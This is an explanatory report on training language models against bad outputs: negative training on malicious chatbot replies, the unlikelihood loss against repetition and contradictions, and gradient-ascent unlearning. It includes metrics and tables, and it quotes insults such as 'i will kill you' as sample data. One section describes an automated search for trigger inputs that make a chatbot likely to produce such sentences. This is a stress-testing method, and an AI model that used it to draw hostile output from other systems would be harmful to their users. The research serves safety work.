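# Unlikelihood training on toxic examples and gradient-ascent unlearning

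## How a language model learns, and how it can be trained on what not to say

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Developers ordinarily train it on text that people wrote, which raises the probability of the words those people used. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups added training on counterexamples, such as insults and contradictions, to lower the probability of the words in them. From 2022, other researchers used nearly the same training update for machine unlearning, which means removing data or behaviour that a model has already learned.

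### Scores, probabilities and replies

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context the network computes one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the context is "You are" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

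| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit after a change | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |
| kind | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.576 |
| late | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 |

Only the logit of "stupid" changed, but the other two tokens also became more probable because the probabilities must sum to one. They gained in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so "kind" is still 2.7 times as probable as "late". In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the probability taken from one insult goes mostly to tokens that were already likely in that position, which may well include another insult.

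To write a reply, the program picks a token, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so "late", at 0.090 in the original column, would be picked about once in eleven tries. Sampling can therefore produce a malicious reply even when it isn't the most probable one.

### Likelihood training, forwards and backwards

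Likelihood training works through human text one token at a time. At each position, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continued "You are kind", the loss in the original column is 1.41. After the change it is 0.55. The training program averages such losses over a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

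new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Gradient ascent is the same calculation with a plus sign instead of a minus sign. It raises the loss on the chosen text, and so lowers the text's log-probability. For "You are stupid", it would raise the loss from 0.41 towards, say, the 1.55 in the changed column, and then further.

It is difficult to decide how far gradient ascent should lower a token's probability p. The loss, −log p, cannot fall below zero, which limits descent, but it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Ascent can therefore keep pushing p down long after the token has stopped appearing in practice.

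The table is also misleading because it implies that a logit can be adjusted on its own. Training can only change weights, and the same weights produce the logits in every other context. An update that makes "stupid" less likely in an insult may also make it less likely in a sentence about a stupid mistake, or change the probabilities of "you" and "are". Anyone who trains on negative examples therefore has to check what else has changed.

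### Perplexity, F1 and toxicity scores

Perplexity is the exponential of the average likelihood loss on a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a sharp rise after further training is a sign of damage. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. This dependence matters little when comparing one model before and after an intervention, but it makes many comparisons between different models invalid.

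Perplexity depends on both how often a model is right and how confident it is. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time. A model that is right 90% of the time, at 99% confidence, has a perplexity of 1.60. One that is right only 85% of the time, at 85% confidence, looks better because its perplexity is lower, at 1.53.

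A model with low perplexity on human text may still write badly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. First, likelihood training fits the whole distribution over next tokens, while greedy decoding picks only the most likely token at each step. Second, training concerns only the next token, but when a model writes a longer passage, each error becomes part of the context for what follows.

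Some researchers use "perplexity" differently, to mean how surprising a model's output is to a second model. A low score on this measure can be a sign of damage, since a model that repeats itself could easily get one. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a handful of continuations scored this way. A string of repetitions and a very simple sentence had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of "carrot" had the highest.

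F1 overlap compares a model's reply with a person's reply in the same conversation. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the person's reply, and recall is the share of the person's words that also occur in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If the person wrote "I have two cats" and the model wrote "I do not have two cats", precision is 4/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, even though the two replies contradict each other. "Just a pair of kittens" means nearly the same as the person's reply but scores zero because they share no words. Conversation allows so many good replies that even strong chatbots of 2020 scored below 0.2 on average, and F1 is useful mainly for spotting a large drop.

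A toxicity classifier is a separate model, trained on comments that people have rated, that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers have relied mainly on Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) uses Perspective's definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion. It takes a score of 0.7 to mean greater certainty that a text is toxic than a score of 0.5, not greater severity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers on or using the tool, doubts even that interpretation, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real body of text.

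Perspective flags harmless text and misses toxic text. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it over-flags African-American English and misses hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. It also scores each text in isolation, so "I agree" looks harmless even when it follows a slur. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after that.

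Such scores can also mislead when used to judge whether detoxification has worked. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from strongly detoxified models, and the raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that some of it still received. Past a certain point, a falling score may reflect fewer false alarms rather than fewer insults.

A toxicity score near zero is easy to reach. A model that answers every message with "I'm not sure what to say" would get one, and so would a model that prints random characters. Perplexity on human text will usually identify the second model but can miss the first. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared chatbot safety methods, including a model that had learned to change the subject and produced flagged replies only 0.05% of the time. Its perplexity was 18.2, against 17.3 without the safety training,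 but its F1 overlap had fallen from 0.153 to 0.072 because it also changed the subject in harmless conversations.

### Why chatbots returned abuse

Chatbots were producing abuse well before large language models. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, 16 hours after launch, when it began posting racial slurs and attacks on users. Some users had apparently set out to teach it to do this. The models of 2019 and 2020 could learn abuse without such a campaign, because their developers trained them on enormous collections of online conversation, mostly from Reddit. Likelihood training raises the probability of a hostile answer to a hostile message, just as it does for any other common pattern.

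Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on human replies from Reddit, and it flagged 16.5% of them. It flagged 3.9% of replies in conversations written by paid workers who had been told to avoid toxic language. When a model with 2.7 billion weights, trained only on Reddit, replied to the Reddit conversations, the classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies.

The problem included agreement with offensive comments as well as outright insults. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had annotators label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensiveness and for whether each reply agreed with earlier comments. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of inoffensive ones. The researchers suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who do reply tend to share its view. DialoGPT and GPT-3, two models of the period, were almost twice as likely to agree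 with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

Users often provoked chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person.

### What to do with a toxic example

One of the training examples that Xu and colleagues print pairs the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" with the reply "I accept that I hate you too." A developer who finds such a pair can delete it, replace the reply, or train the model to make the reply less likely.

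The simplest approach is to delete toxic text from the training data, which does help. Welbl and colleagues removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.05 from a web corpus and trained a model on the remaining 22%. They then drew 25 continuations for each of a large set of toxic prompts. The model trained on the full corpus produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the prompts, compared with 41% for the model trained on the filtered corpus. But the filtered models also became worse at modelling text, particularly text by and about marginalised groups. Xu and colleagues add that a model trained without any abusive text has no example of how to answer abuse and might copy it back. Filtering out particular phrases is even less effective. DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases, but the model still produced offensive replies. Baheti and colleagues found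 profanity in only 3.35% of these, compared with 66.47% of offensive replies by Reddit users.

Replacement keeps the hostile message and puts a safe reply after it, such as an offer to talk about something else. Training then uses ordinary gradient descent, with no reply to make less likely. However, someone has to choose the safe replies, and a model trained on the same few evasions thousands of times may use them everywhere, as the fall in F1 showed.

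The remaining option, and the subject of this report, is to keep both the message and the hostile reply and train the model to make that reply less probable. This uses the developer's knowledge that the reply is wrong, without requiring anyone to write a better one. However, a penalty on "I hate you too" doesn't specify which words should become more probable, so the penalty alone does not make a polite sentence more likely than a meaningless one.

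For that reason most such methods train on two collections of text at once. The literature on unlearning has names for them. The forget set holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. The part of the loss that protects the model's other abilities is the retain term, and the whole usually has this form:

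total loss = loss that pushes the forget set down + λ × ordinary loss on the retain set

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. Researchers used this two-part arrangement before it had its current names. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, found in preliminary experiments that making bad replies less likely was not enough, so they added ordinary training on good data to help the model "retain its original performance".

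The correspondence is not exact, because a forget set typically contains text the model has trained on, and the aim is to undo that training. He and Glass wrote their malicious replies by hand and cared only whether the model could produce them, not whether it had ever seen them.

The main steps came in this order:

- **March 2019:** He and Glass propose negative training, which lowers the log-probability of bad replies.
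- **August 2019:** Welleck and colleagues introduce the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), at first against repetition.
- **November 2019:** Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, apply that loss to dialogue with labelled contradictions.
- **From 2022:** researchers use gradient ascent to make language models unlearn chosen text.

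## Negative training on malicious replies, 2019

Negative training grew out of research into whether a chatbot trained on polite conversation could still give malicious replies. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) wrote a list of 1,000 malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and "i will kill you", and checked whether any message would make a chatbot likely to reply with one of them. They trained their chatbots on three datasets: Ubuntu, which contains chat logs of people helping each other with technical problems; Switchboard, which contains transcribed telephone calls on assigned topics; and OpenSubtitles, which contains film dialogue and is the only one with many insults.

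With greedy decoding, the models trained on Ubuntu and Switchboard produced none of the malicious sentences on the list, and those trained on OpenSubtitles produced at most 6.6%. Sampling was less safe. For 16.7% of the sentences, He and Glass found a message that led an Ubuntu model to give every word of the malicious sentence at least the probability of a typical word in a real reply. The figure was 29.4% on OpenSubtitles and close to zero on Switchboard.

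People giving technical support rarely threaten each other. He and Glass trace the Ubuntu model's "i will kill you" partly to computing, where users "kill" a program that has stopped responding, and partly to jokes about what someone's mother will do if they wipe her computer. More than 70% of the malicious sentences that passed their strictest test on Ubuntu did not appear in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. The model had put them together from harmless parts, so a developer could not have prevented them by deleting toxic examples. He and Glass concluded that ordinary training had taught the model only "what to say", and never "what not to say". They published their remedy, negative training, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020.

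### From expected risk to gradient ascent

The derivation starts from the chance that the chatbot gives a bad reply. He and Glass define c(x, y) as 1 if the reply y to the message x is bad, and as 0 otherwise. The expected risk is the average of c over the messages that the chatbot might receive and the replies that it would sample:

L(θ) = E_x [ Σ_y P(y | x) · c(x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E_x for the average over messages, and P(y | x) for the probability of the whole reply. For a single message, the sum is the total probability of the bad replies.

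Gradient descent on this risk requires its gradient. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P · ∇log P. Substituting this into the risk gives

∇L(θ) = E_x [ Σ_y P(y | x) · c(x, y) · ∇log P(y | x) ]

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this substitution the log-derivative trick. Nobody can add up every possible reply, but the factor P(y | x) makes the sum an average over replies that the model samples. A program can therefore draw some replies, ignore the good ones, for which c is zero, and compute ∇log P for the bad ones. The descent step for one bad reply is

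new weights = old weights − step size × ∇log P(y | x)

This step lowers log P(y | x), the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so it is gradient ascent on that loss. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses the same expression as the loss for gradient-ascent unlearning.

In practice, He and Glass depart from the derivation. They take a sentence from their list instead of waiting for the model to sample a malicious reply, and they apply the full step to it, which drops the factor P(y | x). For a malicious reply with a probability of one in a million, the full step is a million times its contribution to the exact gradient. The exact contribution also shrinks as the reply becomes rarer, but the step that He and Glass take is not scaled down in this way.

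The version whose updates shrink as a token becomes less likely has since had some success elsewhere. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) penalised a model's own wrong answers to mathematics problems. In their analysis, the update for each token is scaled by the token's own probability, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This training raised the share of test problems that a model with 7 billion weights solved at the first attempt from 63.2% to 75.7%, although the researchers never rewarded correct answers. With the full step, He and Glass had to decide separately when to stop.

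### The loop and its stopping rule

For each malicious sentence on the training list, the program works as follows:

1. An automated search looks for a message, which He and Glass call a trigger input, that makes the sentence too probable as a reply.
2. If the sentence passes a set threshold, the program takes an ascent step on that message and sentence.
3. It then takes an ordinary descent step on a message and reply from the normal training data.
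4. It repeats the two steps until the sentence no longer passes the threshold.

The program goes through the list 20 times and searches again on each pass, because a sentence that has become improbable after one message may still be likely after another. The weight λ on the normal data is 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for Switchboard and OpenSubtitles.

The threshold is the average log-probability per word that the original model gives to real replies in conversations outside its training data. On Ubuntu this is −4.08, which corresponds to a perplexity of 59.49, or a probability of about 1 in 59. In the stricter of two tests, a malicious sentence counts as a hit only if every token, including the end-of-sentence token, reaches the threshold. The looser test uses the average over the sentence, so common words can make up for an unlikely insult. Each test also has a version that requires the trigger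 input to resemble something a person might type, since the search otherwise tends to return ungrammatical messages.

A reply can count as a hit even if users would rarely see it. "You are stupid" has four tokens with the end marker, and if each had a probability of 1 in 59, the model would sample the sentence about once in 12 million replies to that message. Any particular human reply is similarly improbable, because there are so many possible replies. He and Glass required that a chatbot not assign an insult as high a probability as what a person actually said.

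The same threshold limits the ascent. Under the stricter test, the program stops as soon as one word of the sentence falls below 1 in 59, rather than pushing the probability to zero. It does not train against the sentence again unless a later search finds another message that makes it a hit. Together with the steps on normal data, this limit probably helps explain why these models did not collapse as later ones did. The unlikelihood loss has a limit built into its formula.

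### Hit rates and perplexity

Each chatbot was a small LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. It had a single hidden layer of 600 units. Its input was only the previous sentence, cut to 15 words, and its replies were at most 20 words long. The training data contained 1.2 million words for Switchboard, 16 million for Ubuntu and 36 million for OpenSubtitles.

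He and Glass wrote 500 malicious sentences to train against and another 500 to test whether the effect carried over to other sentences. They trained a second model to paraphrase the training sentences, and in some runs they added 500 or 2,000 of its paraphrases to the training set. No test sentence appeared in any training set.

| Ubuntu model | Hit rate on the test list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
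| Before negative training | 12.6% | 59.49 |
| After training on 500 sentences | 2% | 60.42 |
| With 2,000 added paraphrases | 0% | 62.11 |

The number of test sentences that passed the threshold fell from 63 to 10, and then to none. Perplexity rose by 1.6% with the original list and by 4.4% with the larger one. He and Glass compared replies to ordinary Switchboard messages before and after training and saw little change. For example, one model's reply changed from "i love the game" to "i love it".

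He and Glass write that negative training brought the hit rate below 5% on the sentences it trained against, but their results for OpenSubtitles include rates of 5.8% and 5.2% after 20 rounds. The normal data is a likely reason. Film dialogue contains many malicious sentences, and with λ at 1, the descent steps on this data could restore some of what the ascent steps removed.

The test list is also an easy test of generalisation, because its sentences closely resemble the training sentences. For example, the training list has "you are stupid" and "you are broken", and the test list has "you are so stupid" and "are you broken". The results therefore show that the effect spreads to rewordings of known insults, but they give little evidence about whether it spreads to kinds of hostility not on the training list.

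A hit rate of 0% also does not prove that no trigger input exists. In their earlier study, He and Glass tested the search on 500 ordinary replies their chatbot had already given, so each had at least one trigger input. For an Ubuntu model of the type they later used for negative training, the search found a trigger input for 82.8% of the replies. The later experiments allowed the search fewer attempts, so the true hit rates, both before and after training, may be higher than reported.

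### Damage to common words

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an ascent step on "i hate you" can lower the probabilities of "i" and "you" as well as "hate". The insults vary across the list, but words such as "you" recur, so training penalises them repeatedly. He and Glass found that the most frequent words in the list sometimes became improbable in normal text too, especially when λ was small.

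Their fix, frequent word avoiding, leaves the most frequent words of the malicious list out of the ascent step. For "i hate you", only "hate" receives a negative gradient, not "i", "you" or the end-of-sentence token. The program only has to count words, so the method requires no judgement about meaning.

Word counts are only a rough guide to which words make a sentence malicious. He and Glass plotted word probabilities on OpenSubtitles and found that negative training had made almost every word in the malicious sentences less probable, although frequent word avoiding reduced this effect. They would have liked to penalise only "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge". They left open whether negative training could teach a model "manners" rather than making it avoid certain words.

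A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied a method that samples several answers to a question, rewards the right ones and penalises every token of the wrong ones equally. A wrong answer often shares most of its steps with a right one, so the penalty can keep the right answer's probability from rising, or even lower it. Removing the penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%, so the researchers kept them but reduced the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm to correct answers. This is a more precise form of frequent word avoiding, but it requires correct answers to the same question for comparison. He and Glass had none, because nobody had written a good reply to each trigger input.

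### Overused replies and the end-of-sentence token

He and Glass also used negative training against a harmless fault. With greedy decoding, their chatbots gave the same dull replies, often "i don't know", to very different messages. During training, the program counted the model's replies. Whenever one exact reply exceeded a chosen share of recent output, such as 1%, the program took an ascent step on it and a descent step on the person's actual reply in the data.

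At first, negative training made the replies long and ungrammatical. One of them ended "real valid deterrent crime crime yeah i'm satisfied trying not to". He and Glass blamed the end-of-sentence token, which occurs in every negative example. Each ascent step makes the model a little less likely to end its reply, and a small model soon produces nonsense when it continues past the point where the reply should have ended.

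Later work on a very different task supports this explanation. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-weight model's replies grew unexpectedly long during training on arithmetic puzzles. The researchers repeated the training once with only the positive updates and once with only the negative ones. Only the negative updates lengthened the replies, which the researchers attribute to the falling probability of the end token.

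For their chatbots, He and Glass reduced the negative gradient on the end token to a tenth. Removing it, as they had done for malicious sentences, made the replies extremely short. They do not explain why, but the softmax function may be the reason. If training lowers the probability of every other word in an overused reply but exempts the end token, the end token gains some of the probability the other words lose.

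With this correction, and the strictest limit on repetition that they report for each collection, the results were as follows.

| Collection | Share of the most common reply, before | After | In human replies | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 59.49 | 60.06 |
| Switchboard | 37.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 42.81 | 44.32 |
| OpenSubtitles | 20% | 0.6% | 0.47% | 70.81 | 75.71 |

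The model's most common reply became about as common as the most common human reply in the same data. Perplexity again rose most on OpenSubtitles, by 7%. He and Glass add that replies deteriorated when they set the limit on repetition too low, and that more varied replies were sometimes unrelated to the message.

He and Glass then asked four people to compare replies from before and after this training, with 300 comparisons for each collection. On Switchboard, the raters preferred the new reply in 36.4% of cases and the old one in 18.3%, and called the rest ties. On Ubuntu, the figures were 21.3% and 14.0%. He and Glass report a significant advantage on all three collections, but on OpenSubtitles the figures were 22.6% and 19.0%, or about 68 comparisons to 57, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The raters judged only the models trained against overused replies, so the evidence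 that training against malicious sentences left the chatbots fluent is limited to perplexity and a few printed examples.

The method for reducing overused replies did much worse in an independent test. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, applied it to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a reply from 0 to 1 by the word sequences it shares with a human reply. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, BLEU fell from 0.395 to 0.183. On OpenSubtitles it fell from 0.353 to 0.216, whereas He and Glass had reported a slight rise on that collection, from 0.502 to 0.526. Human raters found the replies less fluent than those of the researchers' own method in 91.3% of comparisons, and that method was about as fluent as a model with no negative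 training.

Li, Feng and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and their list of settings does not mention the reduced penalty on the end token. If they did not reduce it, He and Glass's explanation would predict long, rambling replies. When they switched to a decoding method that compares several candidate replies, and adjusted it for length, the replies became shorter and BLEU recovered to 0.334, compared with 0.372 for the ordinary model.

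They also offer a different explanation, which adjusting the end token would not address. The program counts exact replies, so a model can avoid the penalty by adding something rare and meaningless to a common phrase. One of their negatively trained chatbots, told that a phone kept turning itself off, began its reply "I see. Is a part of the most important things." Because the words after the dull opening vary, the program counts each such reply as new and never penalises it.

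## The unlikelihood loss, from repetition to labelled bad replies

He and Glass penalised dull replies with the ordinary loss in reverse. In August 2019, five months after He and Glass's first draft, Welleck and colleagues at New York University and Facebook's AI laboratory proposed a different loss for a related fault, the tendency of language models to repeat themselves. Welleck's group was not working on insults or conversation.

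### Repetitive text

Welleck and colleagues trained a Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words, and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. After a passage about an aircraft in trouble, the model repeated "We're going to crash" until it reached the length limit. On average, 43% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human-written text.

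The usual remedies for repetition changed the decoding method. Beam blocking stops the program from writing the same sequence of words twice, even when the repetition belongs in the text. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Neither method changes the model's probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues argued that the probabilities were the problem. When the context was human text, the model's most probable next word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word. The model therefore favoured repetition even when the context contained none of its own mistakes.

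### The loss and its weight

For a token c that should not come next, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p(c))

Since 1 − p(c) is the probability that the model picks anything other than c, this is ordinary likelihood training on the outcome "not c". In the earlier example, where "stupid" had a probability of 0.665 after "You are", the loss is 1.09. It falls to 0.24 at a probability of 0.212 and to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it lowers the unwanted token's probability less strongly as that probability shrinks, so it needs no separate stopping threshold like the one He and Glass set.

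Where there are several unwanted tokens, the losses are added together. Welleck and colleagues combined this sum with ordinary training at every position in the text:

loss at position t = −log p(x_t) − α × Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

Here x_t is the actual next token, the sum runs over the unwanted tokens at that position, and α is the weight on the unlikelihood term. A larger α strengthens the penalty, unlike the λ of He and Glass, which multiplied the ordinary loss.

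In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. If the passage so far is "The cat chased the" and the next word is "dog", the loss penalises "the", "cat" and "chased". The method needs no labels, and it discourages common words as well as repeated ones, because common words have nearly always appeared earlier in the passage.

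Most of the words in that set are harmless, though, and the model may have had no tendency to repeat them. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that such a broad set adds noise to the training. They also point out that lowering the probability of some words can raise the probability of others that are neither correct nor repeated. Their method compares the correct word directly with a limited number of recent ones.

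### Penalising what the model actually writes

The token-level version has another weakness, which is that the model only ever sees human text as context. It never meets a passage that has already begun to loop. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version, which works on the model's own output:

1. The program takes the first 50 tokens of a training passage.
2. The model continues them with 100 tokens of its own, by greedy decoding.
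3. The program marks every token in the continuation that belongs to a word sequence the text already contained.
4. An update lowers the probability of the marked tokens with the same loss, −log(1 − p).

Half of the updates were of this kind. The other half continued whichever training the model had received before, so it kept learning from human text. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

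The table gives the results on test passages. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several partial continuations, ten here, and returns the most probable one it finds.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding | With beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
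| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The token-level version raised perplexity by 5% and left most of the repetition. The sequence-level version removed far more of it. This version did not raise perplexity, probably because it penalises only the tokens that the model has just misused.

Penalising randomly chosen tokens also reduced repetition, but not when the penalty covered most tokens. In a further experiment on validation passages, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, and repetition under greedy decoding fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. The output was so repetitive that a random penalty often hit a repeated word. When they penalised a random 90%, repetition was 43.4%, no better than before, and the number of different words in the model's continuations halved, from 10,600 to 5,300. Perplexity rose by only 8%, so it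 did not reflect most of this damage.

### What readers preferred

Crowd workers compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both kinds of unlikelihood training to the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons (82%). They preferred the model with only token-level training in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance.

The comparison with the decoding remedies was closer. Crowd workers preferred the unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling by 47 to 33 and to beam blocking by 50 to 34, but neither difference was statistically significant. Other language researchers, who did not know which model was which, preferred it by 30 to 6 and 25 to 9. So the claim that people prefer the method to the decoding remedies depends on 70 choices by these researchers. Crowd workers still preferred the real Wikipedia text to the best unlikelihood model, by 46 to 26.

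Welleck and colleagues also tried the sequence-level version on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2019. Repetition was 50.6% in the original model, 46.0% after ordinary training on Wikipedia and 4.2% after unlikelihood training. They write that language modelling quality held up. Perplexity fell from 20.75 in the original model to 18.49 after unlikelihood training, but ordinary training on the same collection lowered it further, to 15.82. Part of that gap may be because some of the unlikelihood updates used generated text instead of human text.

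Later tests on the smallest GPT-2 model gave mixed results. Jiang and colleagues found that the combined method reduced repetition from 50.9% to 14.4% but raised perplexity by about 5%. They had to cut the step size for the sequence-level updates to a tenth of what they used elsewhere, because otherwise the model filled its text with ungrammatical repetition. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) reduced repetition to 5.6% on average with the sequence-level updates, but their five runs varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Both groups compared unlikelihood training with methods of their own. The method clearly reduces repetition, but the size of the reduction depends on the settings.

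### From repeated words to bad replies

*Don't Say That!*, by Li and colleagues, applied the loss to dialogue. Several of them had also worked on the paper that introduced it. *Don't Say That!* appeared at the July 2020 meeting where He and Glass presented negative training. It também begins with repetition. On ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions, unlikelihood training cut the share of repeated word sequences within an answer from 61.7% to 5.5% and raised F1 overlap with human answers from 0.130 to 0.183.

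Penalizing one kind of repetition could encourage another. In a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, the ordinary model copied too much from the article it was given. A penalty on copying reduced this, but repetition within the model's own replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalizing both lowered repetition to 0.9%, but reduced copying less than the copying penalty alone did.

A program can find repeated words by counting, but it can't find contradictions or insults that way. Lagutin and colleagues cite toxicity as a case where negative examples may be hard to construct. A classifier can score a whole reply as toxic without identifying which tokens made it toxic.

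Li and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the whole reply. They assume two collections of messages and replies, one in which the replies are good and one in which they are bad. The model gets ordinary training on the first, while in the second every token of the reply counts as unwanted at the position where it stands:

loss = −Σ_t log p(good reply's token t) − α × Σ_t log(1 − p(bad reply's token t))

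Each token's probability depends on the message and on the earlier tokens of the same reply. In one of Li and colleagues' examples of a contradiction, a speaker says "I do not like running though" and then "I love running". The loss penalises "I" as the first word, "love" as the word after "I", and "running" as the word after "I love". Beginning a reply with "I" is fine, and He and Glass would have exempted the word because it is so common. Li and colleagues instead rely on the good replies, many of which also begin with "I", to raise its probability again.

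This is the form of the loss needed for training on toxic data. A developer can put a message and a hostile reply to it in the second collection without marking the offensive words. The good replies can belong to different messages. Many later methods have stricter data requirements. Direct preference optimization, for example, requires a preferred and a rejected reply to the same message.

Li and colleagues tested it on contradictions such as the one about running, not on toxic replies, so their results are evidence only about consistency.

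### The contradiction tests

The examples came from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs taken from conversations in which each speaker has a short character description. The labels, based on crowd workers' records of the facts each sentence expresses, show whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Li and colleagues started with a model trained on 2.2 billion examples of Reddit discussion, then trained it on 110,000 contradictions as bad replies and about 310,000 other pairs as good ones.

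The good replies included two types that follow from the first sentence. "Entailing" replies come from the same conversation as the first sentence. "Triple-entailing" replies match it only in the recorded facts, so they may be less natural replies and their labels are noisier.

In the first test, the model received one sentence and assigned a probability to a second. The last column gives the share of cases in which the acceptable reply had a lower perplexity than a contradiction, meaning the model rated it as more likely.

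| Second sentence | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, unlikelihood training | More likely than a contradiction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | 8.54 | 9.1 | 72%, 96% |
| Triple-entailing | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41%, 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18%, 78% |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | – |
| Ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | – |

Before unlikelihood training, the model gave a contradiction a higher probability than a neutral reply 82% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared wording, since a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. After training, the perplexity of contradictions was about 20 times as high, a rise that makes a ten-token sentence about ten trillion times less probable. Yet a contradiction was still more likely than the neutral reply in 22% of cases, so the training must have barely affected many contradictions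 despite the high average.

This raised perplexity by only 4% on ordinary dialogue but by 52% on the triple-entailing replies. Those were among the good replies that the other half of the loss trained the model to make more probable. A likely reason is that they state the same facts as many of the contradictions, in similar words, so their probability fell along with that of the contradictions.

The damage did not appear in a second test, in which the model saw a whole conversation instead of one sentence. The perplexity of triple-entailing replies fell from 23.3 to 21.5, and that of neutral replies from 45.1 to 40.3. But the perplexity of contradictions also rose much less than in the first test, from 35.9 to 63.5. The share of neutral replies that were more likely than a contradiction rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tests. The valid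 replies may have escaped damage because the push against contradictions was weaker.

In both tests, the comparison model was not trained on Dialogue NLI, while the unlikelihood model was trained on the good and bad replies in that dataset. Some of the improvement in ranking therefore probably comes from the good replies. The rise in the perplexity of contradictions is easier to attribute to the penalty.

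A few printed examples suggest that the model had learned more than which words to avoid. When the speaker had said "I do not like running though", unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said "I do like running though" instead, the perplexity of "I love running" fell to 3.1 and that of "I despise running" rose to 247.1.

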